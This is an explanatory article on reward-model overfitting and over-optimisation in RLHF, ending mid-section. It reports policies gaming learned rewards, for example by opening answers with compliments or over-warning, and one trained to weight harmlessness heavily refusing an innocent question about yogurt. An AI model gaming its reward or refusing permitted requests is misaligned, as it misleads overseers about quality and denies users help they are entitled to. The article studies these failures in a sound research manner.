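# Overfitting and Over-optimisation of Learned Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning

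## How a reward function is learned and then optimised

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and reward. The system tries something, receives a number that grades the attempt, and changes to earn higher numbers. For a long time programmers wrote the grading rule themselves, for example by giving a point for every moment that a simulated pole stays upright on its cart, or by using the score of a video game. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, but people can compare two answers and say which they prefer. Developers now fit a reward function to large collections of these judgements and use it to grade the system's attempts. The reward function can fit its examples too closely, which is called overfitting. Training can also push the system past the range where the scores are a reliable guide, which is called over-optimisation.

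### Policy, reward and response

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. In the example, a person asked several chatbots who the president of South Africa was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa reply.

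The policy is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Before training, it might assign 30% to the Zuma reply and 5% to the Ramaphosa reply, with the rest spread over many other wordings. The reward is a number assigned to each pair of prompt and response. Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards.

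In textbook reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation in which the system takes its next one, as in a game of chess. Reinforcement learning for chatbots is usually simpler. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as a single action, and the episode ends once that response receives its reward.

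Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned reward in this scheme. Later work copied the recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then produced a starting model by training GPT-3, a general text predictor, to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. For each of a further 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their choices. In the reinforcement learning stage, which used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the policy generated responses, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

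The team could repeat the ranking and the reinforcement learning, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. In practice, most comparisons used responses from models trained only to imitate the contractors, so the reward model was trained on relatively few responses from optimised policies.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. The contractors never supplied scores, though, only choices, and the link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It supposes that each item has some positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of each response is the exponential of its score $r$,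 then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function, $\sigma$, of the score difference. If two replies have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. The probability for the higher-scoring reply rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3. So if a reward model gives the Ramaphosa reply 2.0 and the Zuma reply 1.0, it predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose the Ramaphosa reply.

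Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 0.05 when it scores 3 higher. If the chosen response scores 3 lower, the loss is 3.05, so confident mistakes dominate the early stages of training. Liu and colleagues point out that for a linear scorer, minimising this loss is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

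Because the formula yields probabilities, it can represent disagreement between people, such as the InstructGPT contractors, who agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. It does not represent the reasons for their preferences. The PRISM record shows which reply the person preferred, but not whether they chose it for the correct name, the caution about dates or the fuller sentence. Fitting raises the scores of replies with whatever features tend to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones, which is one way the score can later mislead.

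Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged, so a reward of 4 means nothing on its own. Researchers choose a zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the comparisons alone do not determine how a score on one prompt relates to a score on another.

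### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simpler method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt from the starting model, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model's weights do not change, so all the optimisation comes from the selection. The drawback is that every answer requires generating n responses.

Policy-gradient training changes the weights, so that the policy produces high-scoring responses at the first attempt. The policy writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm works out the advantage $A$, meaning how much better the response scored than was typical. It then changes the weights $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

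$$A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the response more probable. The update makes responses that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely, and training repeats it over thousands of batches. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, limits the size of each step and uses an extra network to estimate the typical score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is popular for training models to reason, draws several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

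Best-of-n sampling can only pick from responses the starting model generates. Each policy-gradient step updates the model from the previous step, so a long run can lead to responses that the starting model would almost never have generated.

The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and starting model $\pi_0$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

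The KL divergence is the average, over the current policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is than it was under the starting model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the starting model chose evenly between two replies, a policy that picks one of them 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 nats, and one that always picks it has a divergence of 0.69 nats. Because the average is over the policy's own responses, the divergence grows large when the policy often writes responses that the starting model almost never wrote.

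For best-of-n the divergence has an exact formula. Line up the starting model's possible responses by score, and let $u$ be the fraction that a given response beats. Keeping the best of n makes that response $n u^{n-1}$ times as probable as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

provided that no two responses tie. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the formula to place their experiments on a common scale. Four samples come to 0.64 nats, 1,000 samples to about 6, and 60,000 to about 10. Distance in this sense becomes expensive quickly: the last 4 nats take sixty times as many samples.

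In RLHF the divergence usually enters the objective itself. Training maximises the expected score minus a penalty for distance,

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the developers choose the number $\beta$. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who ran an earlier version of the pipeline on summaries of Reddit posts, gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to the sort that the reward model met in its own training. How well it does the second job is a matter of dispute.

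The size of $\beta$ strongly affects the policy, as the exact solution shows. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If two responses' scores differ by 1, the odds in favour of the better-scoring response grow by a factor of 2.7 with $\beta = 1$ and by a factor of about 22,000 with $\beta = 0.1$. In the second case, a gap that represented a 73% preference among people becomes near-certainty in the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, inverts this solution to fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without building a separate reward model.

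### Reward models, judges, rubrics and programmed checks

The reward model that outputs a single number is the oldest kind of learned grader that developers used in 2025 and 2026. Many developers now also use a general language model as a judge. They give it instructions, the user's question and one or more responses, and it returns a written verdict or a grade. These judgements can replace the human comparisons used to train a reward model, or they can serve directly as the reward. This costs far less than hiring people, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots.

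A rubric splits the judgement into a list of written criteria for each prompt. A grader scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives this general form. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which a language model marks each criterion as pass or fail and the reward is the fraction passed. A rubric for the South African question might require the current president's name, a warning that the information may be out of date, and an answer of one sentence. The Ramaphosa reply would pass two of the three criteria and receive a reward of 0.67.

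The criteria are written out for anyone to read, but a learned model still decides whether a response meets them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the results varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. Some developers therefore train the grader first. Models of moderate size often struggle with complicated instructions, so *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a smaller grader to match the median mark that several leading models gave sample responses on each rubric criterion.

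Programmed checks don't need a model of human judgement, so there is no reward model to overfit. A maths checker compares the final answer with a known solution, and a unit test runs a piece of code and checks whether the output is right. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But the method needs tasks with a clear correct answer, as *RubricHub* (2026) notes, and most requests to a chatbot have none. Even where an answer exists, someone must still decide what to reward besides correctness, and how much. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and length among the candidates. Many developers combine programmed checks with reward models. According to Lambert, the last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used programmed checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

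### Proxy, true and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that training actually optimises, whatever the grader. The true reward is what the designers want, and usually nobody can measure it directly. Human ratings come closer to it than a reward model's scores do, but they are still opinions that depend on who gives them and when. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

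To find out whether a rising proxy reward still brings better responses, a researcher needs fresh human judgements at many points along many training runs. The differences are often small, so each point requires many labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing the human labellers with a large reward model, whose score, the gold reward, is treated as the truth within the experiment. They used the InstructGPT reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the gold reward at any point without collecting more human labels.

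Preference labels in this setup are less noisy than those from people. The gold model always preferred the response it scored higher, whereas human labellers contradict one another in about a quarter of cases. The gold and proxy models also shared the GPT-3 architecture, and may have shared some weaknesses. If a policy exploits a flaw that both models have, both scores rise and the experiment registers an improvement.

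## Overfitting in the reward model and in the policy

A model overfits when it does better on its training examples than on new examples from the same source, because it has learned details specific to the training examples. To detect this, researchers hold out some examples and measure the loss on them during training. Both losses fall at first. If the held-out loss then rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model has begun to memorise. Training on more examples from the same source shrinks the gap between the two losses. In RLHF, the reward model can overfit its training comparisons, and the policy can overfit its training prompts.

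### How a reward model memorises a comparison

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people would prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the training data contain only one person's judgement of this pair, in favour of A. The loss on that judgement always falls as the gap widens, so training indefinitely would push the gap to infinity.

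| Score gap, A minus B | Predicted share preferring A | Loss on the one judgement seen | Average loss on new judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 2.01 |

The last column is the average of the two losses, weighted 0.6 for a person who chooses A and 0.4 for a person who chooses B. It is lowest at the correct gap. Once the gap reaches 1, the reward model predicts new judgements worse than a coin toss would, although its training loss is still improving.

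There is also a 40% chance that the one person chose B. Training then widens the gap in the wrong direction, and at a gap of −3 the average loss on new judgements is 1.85. Repeated judgements of the same pair would solve the problem, because the loss has a finite minimum when each response has won at least once. Three judges would all agree 28% of the time, and ten judges less than 1% of the time. But developers usually spend their labelling budget on single judgements of many different pairs.

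An inflated gap matters a great deal once a policy optimises the score. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 58 if the gap is 0.41, and by about ten trillion if the gap is 3.

A real reward model computes all its scores from one set of weights instead of storing a separate score for each response. What it learns from one pair therefore carries over to others, which limits memorisation but does not prevent it. In the simplest design, the score is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes, and Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 such features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. With fewer comparisons than features, some set of weights will almost always rank every training pair as its judge did, including pairs where the judge was in the minority. Doubling those weights doubles every score gap and lowers the training loss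 again, so the loss has no minimum here either. Developers usually train the layers underneath as well, which gives the model still more freedom.

### Stopping after one pass

The simplest defence is to stop training early. Each training step widens the gap in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.05 once the gap reaches 3. The gap therefore takes many steps to become extreme, and a short run ends before it does.

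OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model for a single epoch, or one pass over the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but that training for several epochs quickly overfitted the model and visibly worsened its held-out loss. At first, the model overfitted even within one epoch. A contractor who ranked nine responses to a prompt produced 36 pairs, with each response in eight of them, so when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model could update on the same response eight times in a single epoch. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step stopped this overfitting and greatly improved held-out accuracy.

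Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, explain mathematically why stopping early works. They study a simplified problem with a handful of possible responses, each with its own score. If all scores start equal, then after one training step on the whole dataset, the difference between two scores is proportional to the difference in the responses' net wins (wins minus losses). A response that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons has 200 net wins, while a response that won its only comparison has one. The second response's score hardly moves, even though it has never lost, because it has been compared only once.

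The one-epoch rule has exceptions. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained many reward models with different settings and picked the best for each combination of base model and data. Eight of these eighteen had trained for two epochs. Several reward models trained for more than one epoch also produced good policies. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of metric. OpenAI's team measured held-out loss, which penalises overconfidence, whereas the benchmark mostly measures how often the reward model ranks the right response first. In the table above, a gap of 5 is far worse than a gap of 0.41 when measured by loss, but the two are equally good when only the ranking counts.

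### Softening the labels

If training stops early, the scores of frequently compared responses may still be far from correct. Zhu and colleagues wanted to train for longer without letting isolated comparisons produce extreme scores. Their main example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first and second responses 1,000 times, and the first and third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, full training gives it an infinitely higher score than the first. A policy that maximises the score will then always choose the third response and get a true reward of zero, entirely because the reward model overfitted.

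Their remedy changes the labels as well as the model. A label starts at 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. After each epoch the algorithm replaces it with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. In their experiments with language models, the prediction had a weight of 0.7. If the model gives the first response a 60% chance of winning and it won, its label drops from 1 to 0.72, and after another epoch with the same prediction to 0.64. When a pair has been compared many times, the scores reach the right values before the labels have changed much. When a pair has been compared only once, the label drifts towards one half first, and the gap between the two responses' scores stays small. The outcome depends on the step sizes and on when training stops. In the paper's analysis, the process has a single stationary point, at which every label is one half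 and every gap is zero.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Ordinary reward models of three sizes, from 125 million to 3 billion parameters, began to overfit after one or two epochs. With softened labels, the held-out loss kept falling until training converged. They then used PPO to optimise a small policy against each kind of reward model. The gold reward fell within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward models but kept rising under those trained on softened labels.

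For both methods, the team picked the version of the reward model with the lowest held-out loss. The ordinary reward models had therefore already benefited from early stopping, yet the policy still over-optimised them. This means that a reward model can be chosen for its low held-out loss and still be easy to exploit. The paper first identifies the loss function's handling of rare comparisons as the root cause of both overfitting and over-optimisation, but its conclusion acknowledges that bias in the preference data may also contribute. Softening cannot remove that bias, because if most judges share a mistaken preference, the model learns it from the common comparisons, which the method relies on most.

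### More comparisons or more passes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how much preference data a reward model needs. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance, whatever their size. Beyond that point, all the models improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Surprisingly, the larger models did not pass the threshold much earlier. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other internal OpenAI results and may be a quirk of their set-up.

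To test whether the threshold arose because small datasets gave the model too few training steps, the team trained for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons and for the same number of steps, one epoch, on 8,000. Random guessing would give a held-out loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one epoch on 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four epochs, and 0.655 after one epoch on 8,000 comparisons. Training for four epochs instead of one did not improve the gold reward after optimisation, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

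This is weaker evidence about memorised noise than it may look. The extra epochs did not raise the held-out loss, so the reward models were short of information and had not visibly overfitted. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, which left no minority judgements to memorise. The team chose the range from 2,000 to 8,000 because performance rises steeply there, so the benefit of more data is probably smaller elsewhere. Even so, training for more epochs on the same comparisons did not replace collecting new ones. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later cite the Gao experiments when they describe reward hacking as especially acute where the reward model had little data.

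### Does held-out accuracy predict a good policy?

If overfitting were the main problem, a developer could choose the reward model that did best on held-out comparisons and expect it to produce the best policy. Gao and colleagues guessed something similar, that two reward models with equal held-out loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of model size and data. They compared held-out loss with the gold reward of the best of 1,000 responses and described the result as weak evidence for their guess.

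Later results for best-of-n sampling are mostly consistent with this. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's average score on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it picked. *RM-Bench* (2024) found the same tendency on code and mathematics.

Reward model accuracy is less closely linked to policy quality when the policy is trained on the reward model's scores. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that accuracy tracked policy quality more closely for best-of-n than for PPO, and that reward models of similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those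 with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to about 60. The team reported the best checkpoint of each run, so the comparison would not show whether a policy improved and then declined.

Some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark did badly when used in PPO. They had started from a different language model than the policy, or were trained on a different set of prompts. A general benchmark cannot detect this mismatch because it measures accuracy on a fixed set of responses, while in PPO the reward model scores the responses that a particular policy generates.

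Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify a further reason. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses. A policy-gradient update depends on each response's advantage over the typical score. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives all the likely ones nearly the same score, every advantage is close to zero and the policy hardly moves. The relevant quantity is the reward variance over the policy's own responses,

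$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

after researchers have put all the reward models on a common scale. The paper proves a lower bound on the time that training needs for a given improvement, and the bound grows as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times longer. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. That fits the closer link between accuracy and results under best-of-n.

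Razin and colleagues used a public reward model as the gold standard for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five ordinary reward models and built a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had very low variance, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues warn that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

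These results concern how fast the policy improves more than how much it improves in the end. For the first couple of epochs, training on some of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models, and sometimes fell. High variance makes the policy learn quickly even when the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but no matching rise in gold reward, because it was inaccurate.

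In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to compare language models trained with different reward models. They trained nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, using a different reward model each time to choose the preferred responses. They then collected 12,190 votes on the copies through Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. The best copy had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, compared with 1178 for the original model, so some of the reward models had brought no measurable benefit. The reward models' scores on RewardBench, the most popular benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the copies' ratings.

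Still, the best predictor that Frick and colleagues tried was accuracy on a different set of comparisons, 16,038 earlier votes from the same website. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average score, perhaps because the policy learns to exploit the weak spots. But these correlations are unstable, because the team tested only nine reward models and picked them largely for their high RewardBench scores.

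Evidence from outside language suggests a tighter link between reward-model accuracy and policy quality. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models for three simulated robots and a driving task, and its more accurate models generally led to better policies. Its method learns how strongly one option beats another as well as which one wins, so it may have improved the spacing of the scores as well as their order. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee good results after training. Very low accuracy is still a reliable sign of poor results, but above that level a developer learns more by testing the reward model on responses from the policy it will train.

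### When the policy overfits

A policy can overfit even when the reward is exactly right. Suppose a policy trains for a very long time on the same hundred maths problems, with a checker that marks final answers correctly. The policy could learn to recognise each problem and produce its answer without working anything out. It would then earn full marks on those problems but do no better than before on new ones.

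In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues tested whether policies overfit. They trained agents on a fixed set of computer-generated game levels, then tested them on new levels. The game's rules determined the reward on both sets, so a faulty reward function could not explain a drop in score on the new levels. Gao and colleagues cite this work among several studies that found overfitting in reinforcement learning. They regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the score on a finite set of examples is used as a proxy for general performance.

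How far a language model overfits its training prompts depends on how much of what it learns on one prompt carries over to others. For some of their proofs, Razin and colleagues use a policy with a separate set of parameters for each prompt. Such a policy can reach the maximum reward on its training prompts while staying the same on all others. Real language models use the same weights for every prompt, so behaviour learned on one prompt tends to appear on others. In the team's experiments, average rewards on the training prompts and on unseen test prompts were nearly identical. The team attributes this to the short training run of six epochs, so the result is weak evidence about long runs on a few prompts.

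Held-out loss can also exaggerate overfitting. As a baseline for InstructGPT, OpenAI trained models to imitate the contractors' answers for 16 epochs, without reinforcement learning. Their held-out loss, which measures how well they predict the exact words of held-out answers, began to rise after the first epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues found that further training improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. The team therefore chose among these models by reward-model score, which predicted human preferences better than held-out loss did.

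Developers can check whether a policy is overfitting to its training prompts by scoring it on new prompts during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, used 75,815 prompts for its RLHF stage and scored the policy on prompts from a separate benchmark every five steps. If the reward had risen on the training prompts but stalled on the benchmark prompts, overfitting would have been a likely cause. But the same reward model scored both sets, so a mistake in the reward model would have raised both scores.

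Finding that kind of mistake requires a scorer other than the reward model used in training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trained policies to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, then rescored their responses with reward models not used in training. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, the policies refused innocent requests, including a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals positive scores, but one of the new models gave them negative scores.

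## What counts as over-optimisation

A policy can over-optimise its reward model without overfitting to its training prompts. For example, a policy may refuse to discuss yogurt because its reward model scores refusals highly. It would refuse on new prompts too, and those refusals would also score highly. The problem comes from using the score as a target, which economists noticed long before machine learning researchers did. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

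Gao and colleagues define over-optimisation as optimising a learned proxy so far that the true objective suffers. The true reward rises with the proxy at first, then peaks and falls, and a policy is over-optimised once it has passed the peak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing a measure higher does nothing for the goal, and strong when it damages the goal. Over-optimisation is the strong version. Gao and colleagues also use the word more loosely, measuring over-optimisation by the gap between proxy and gold reward. But this gap can widen while both rewards are still rising, and further training is then worthwhile.

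Misspecification is a fault in the reward function that exists before policy training begins. Reward hacking is behaviour that gains proxy reward without serving the goal. For example, a policy might learn to open every answer with a compliment because the reward model scores compliments highly, while its answers also become more accurate. This is reward hacking, but the policy is not over-optimised as long as the true reward is still rising on average.

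### From intention to policy

A learned reward can go wrong at several points between what the designers want and what the policy does. The table shows these points for the question about South Africa's president, where the designers want a correct and current answer.

| Gap | What might go wrong | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| From intention to judgements | Most judges don't know who the president is and prefer the shorter reply | Better judgements |
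| From judgements to the sample | Most judges know, but the one who saw this pair did not | More comparisons |
| From the sample to the reward model | The judge chose the correct name, but the reward model learned to favour warnings about dates | More varied comparisons, or a reward model that can fit them better |
| From the reward model to the optimised policy | The policy puts a warning in every sentence, which no response in the comparisons did | Labels on the new policy's responses, or less optimisation |

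More comparisons do not narrow the first gap, because they only measure the judges' mistake more precisely. Experiments with a gold reward leave this gap out, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Real labellers may choose options that only appear to match what they want.

The second and third gaps are hard to separate in practice, since an unlucky sample matters only if the reward model fits it. Lambert, following a 2023 talk by John Schulman, divides the errors differently. Approximation error arises when the reward model cannot represent the judges' preferences, and a larger model may reduce it. Estimation error comes from overfitting the sample, and more data reduces it. Optimisation error arises in training the policy. Lambert considers it an open question which of these errors causes the failures developers see.

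The two remedies for the last gap have different costs. Less optimisation keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can judge, but it gives up whatever improvement lay further out. Fresh labels extend the range in which the scores are reliable, but someone has to supply them. Gao and colleagues estimate how much they might help. In their experiments with reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

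$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where the starting model scores zero and α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose that developers split the same distance into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. With four rounds, the peak would come at four times the distance d and would be four times as high. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short, and they did not test it. The calculation also leaves α unchanged, so fresh labels would not recover the reward lost to errors that are present from the first step, such as random noise in the scores.

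### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to find when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where J is a policy's average total reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no change that raises the proxy can ever lower the true reward.

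Their main theorem is that, if the policy can vary its probabilities freely, two rewards are unhackable only when one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. A proxy that ranks every reply correctly can therefore still be hackable. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle reply earns 1 on both. A policy that gives the best reply 40% of the time and the worst 60% earns 1.2 in true reward but only 0.8 in proxy reward. Moving from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

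The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a weighted sum. In the three-reply example, the weights are the probabilities of the replies, so moving probability between replies changes both averages linearly. Unless the two sets of scores differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, some shift of probability raises one average and lowers the other. This also holds among policies that nearly maximise the proxy, because small shifts in every direction are still possible.

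The theorem has an exception for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the robot either cleans each room or leaves it, it has eight policies. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is then unhackable, while one that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. But the first proxy becomes hackable too if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 90% of the time, earns more proxy reward than one that always cleans only the kitchen, but less true reward. Language models assign probabilities to their responses, so the exception gives little assurance about them.

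*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the main theorem as a special case of a broader result that also covers errors in an agent's model of its environment. It corrects the theorem on finite sets, which fails if the policies' records of visited situations and actions all lie on one line. This is always the case with two policies, where a proxy that distinguishes between them must either agree with the true reward or contradict it.

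In the three-reply example, optimising the proxy completely leads to the best reply, even though the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. The definition of hackability covers every pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would visit and pairs whose true rewards differ only slightly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is arguably too strict, and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating a policy before deployment instead of trusting the reward that trained it. The recommendation is sound, but the theorem does not help a developer tell a good reward model from a bad one, because nearly all of them are hackable.

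### Worse than the starting point

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that a definition that makes that distinction must specify what counts as a reasonable proxy and how bad the result must be to count as hacking. Optimising the negative of the true reward would give terrible results, but nobody would call it hacking, because that reward was never a proxy for the goal. A mediocre policy has not necessarily hacked its reward either.

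One definition uses a reference policy, which in RLHF is the starting model, to decide both what counts as a proxy and what counts as reward hacking. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The proxy may still be very wrong about behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

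One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. Cars optimised for the proxy blocked a motorway on-ramp, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under ordinary driving to about −57,000. In an RLHF experiment where a large reward model stood in for the true reward, the starting model scored 16.37 and the policy optimised without any penalty scored 9.16. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a comparison policy directly on the large reward model because they had found that a policy could hack it too.

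The correlation requirement helps to explain why the true reward rises at first. Take a single prompt and the policies that solve the KL-penalised objective for different values of β. Writing t for 1/β, r for the true reward and r̃ for the proxy, the true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r, \tilde r).$$

At t = 0 the policy is the starting model, so a positive correlation there means a little optimisation helps. The true reward peaks when the covariance under the current policy reaches zero, and falls while the covariance is negative. A correlation measured only on the starting model's responses does not determine how soon the peak comes.

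Laidlaw's correlation pools all prompts. A reward model could therefore give high scores to every response to an easy question and low scores to every response to a hard one, and its scores would correlate with the true reward but would not help in choosing between responses to the same question. Such a reward model would meet the definition of a reasonable proxy, yet optimising it might do harm from the first step.

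### Past the peak but still ahead

A policy that has passed its peak but still beats the starting model is over-optimised under some definitions but not others. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed d(α − βd). The table uses this curve with invented coefficients, α = 4/3 and β = 4/9, which put the peak at about 25 samples and a reward of 1.

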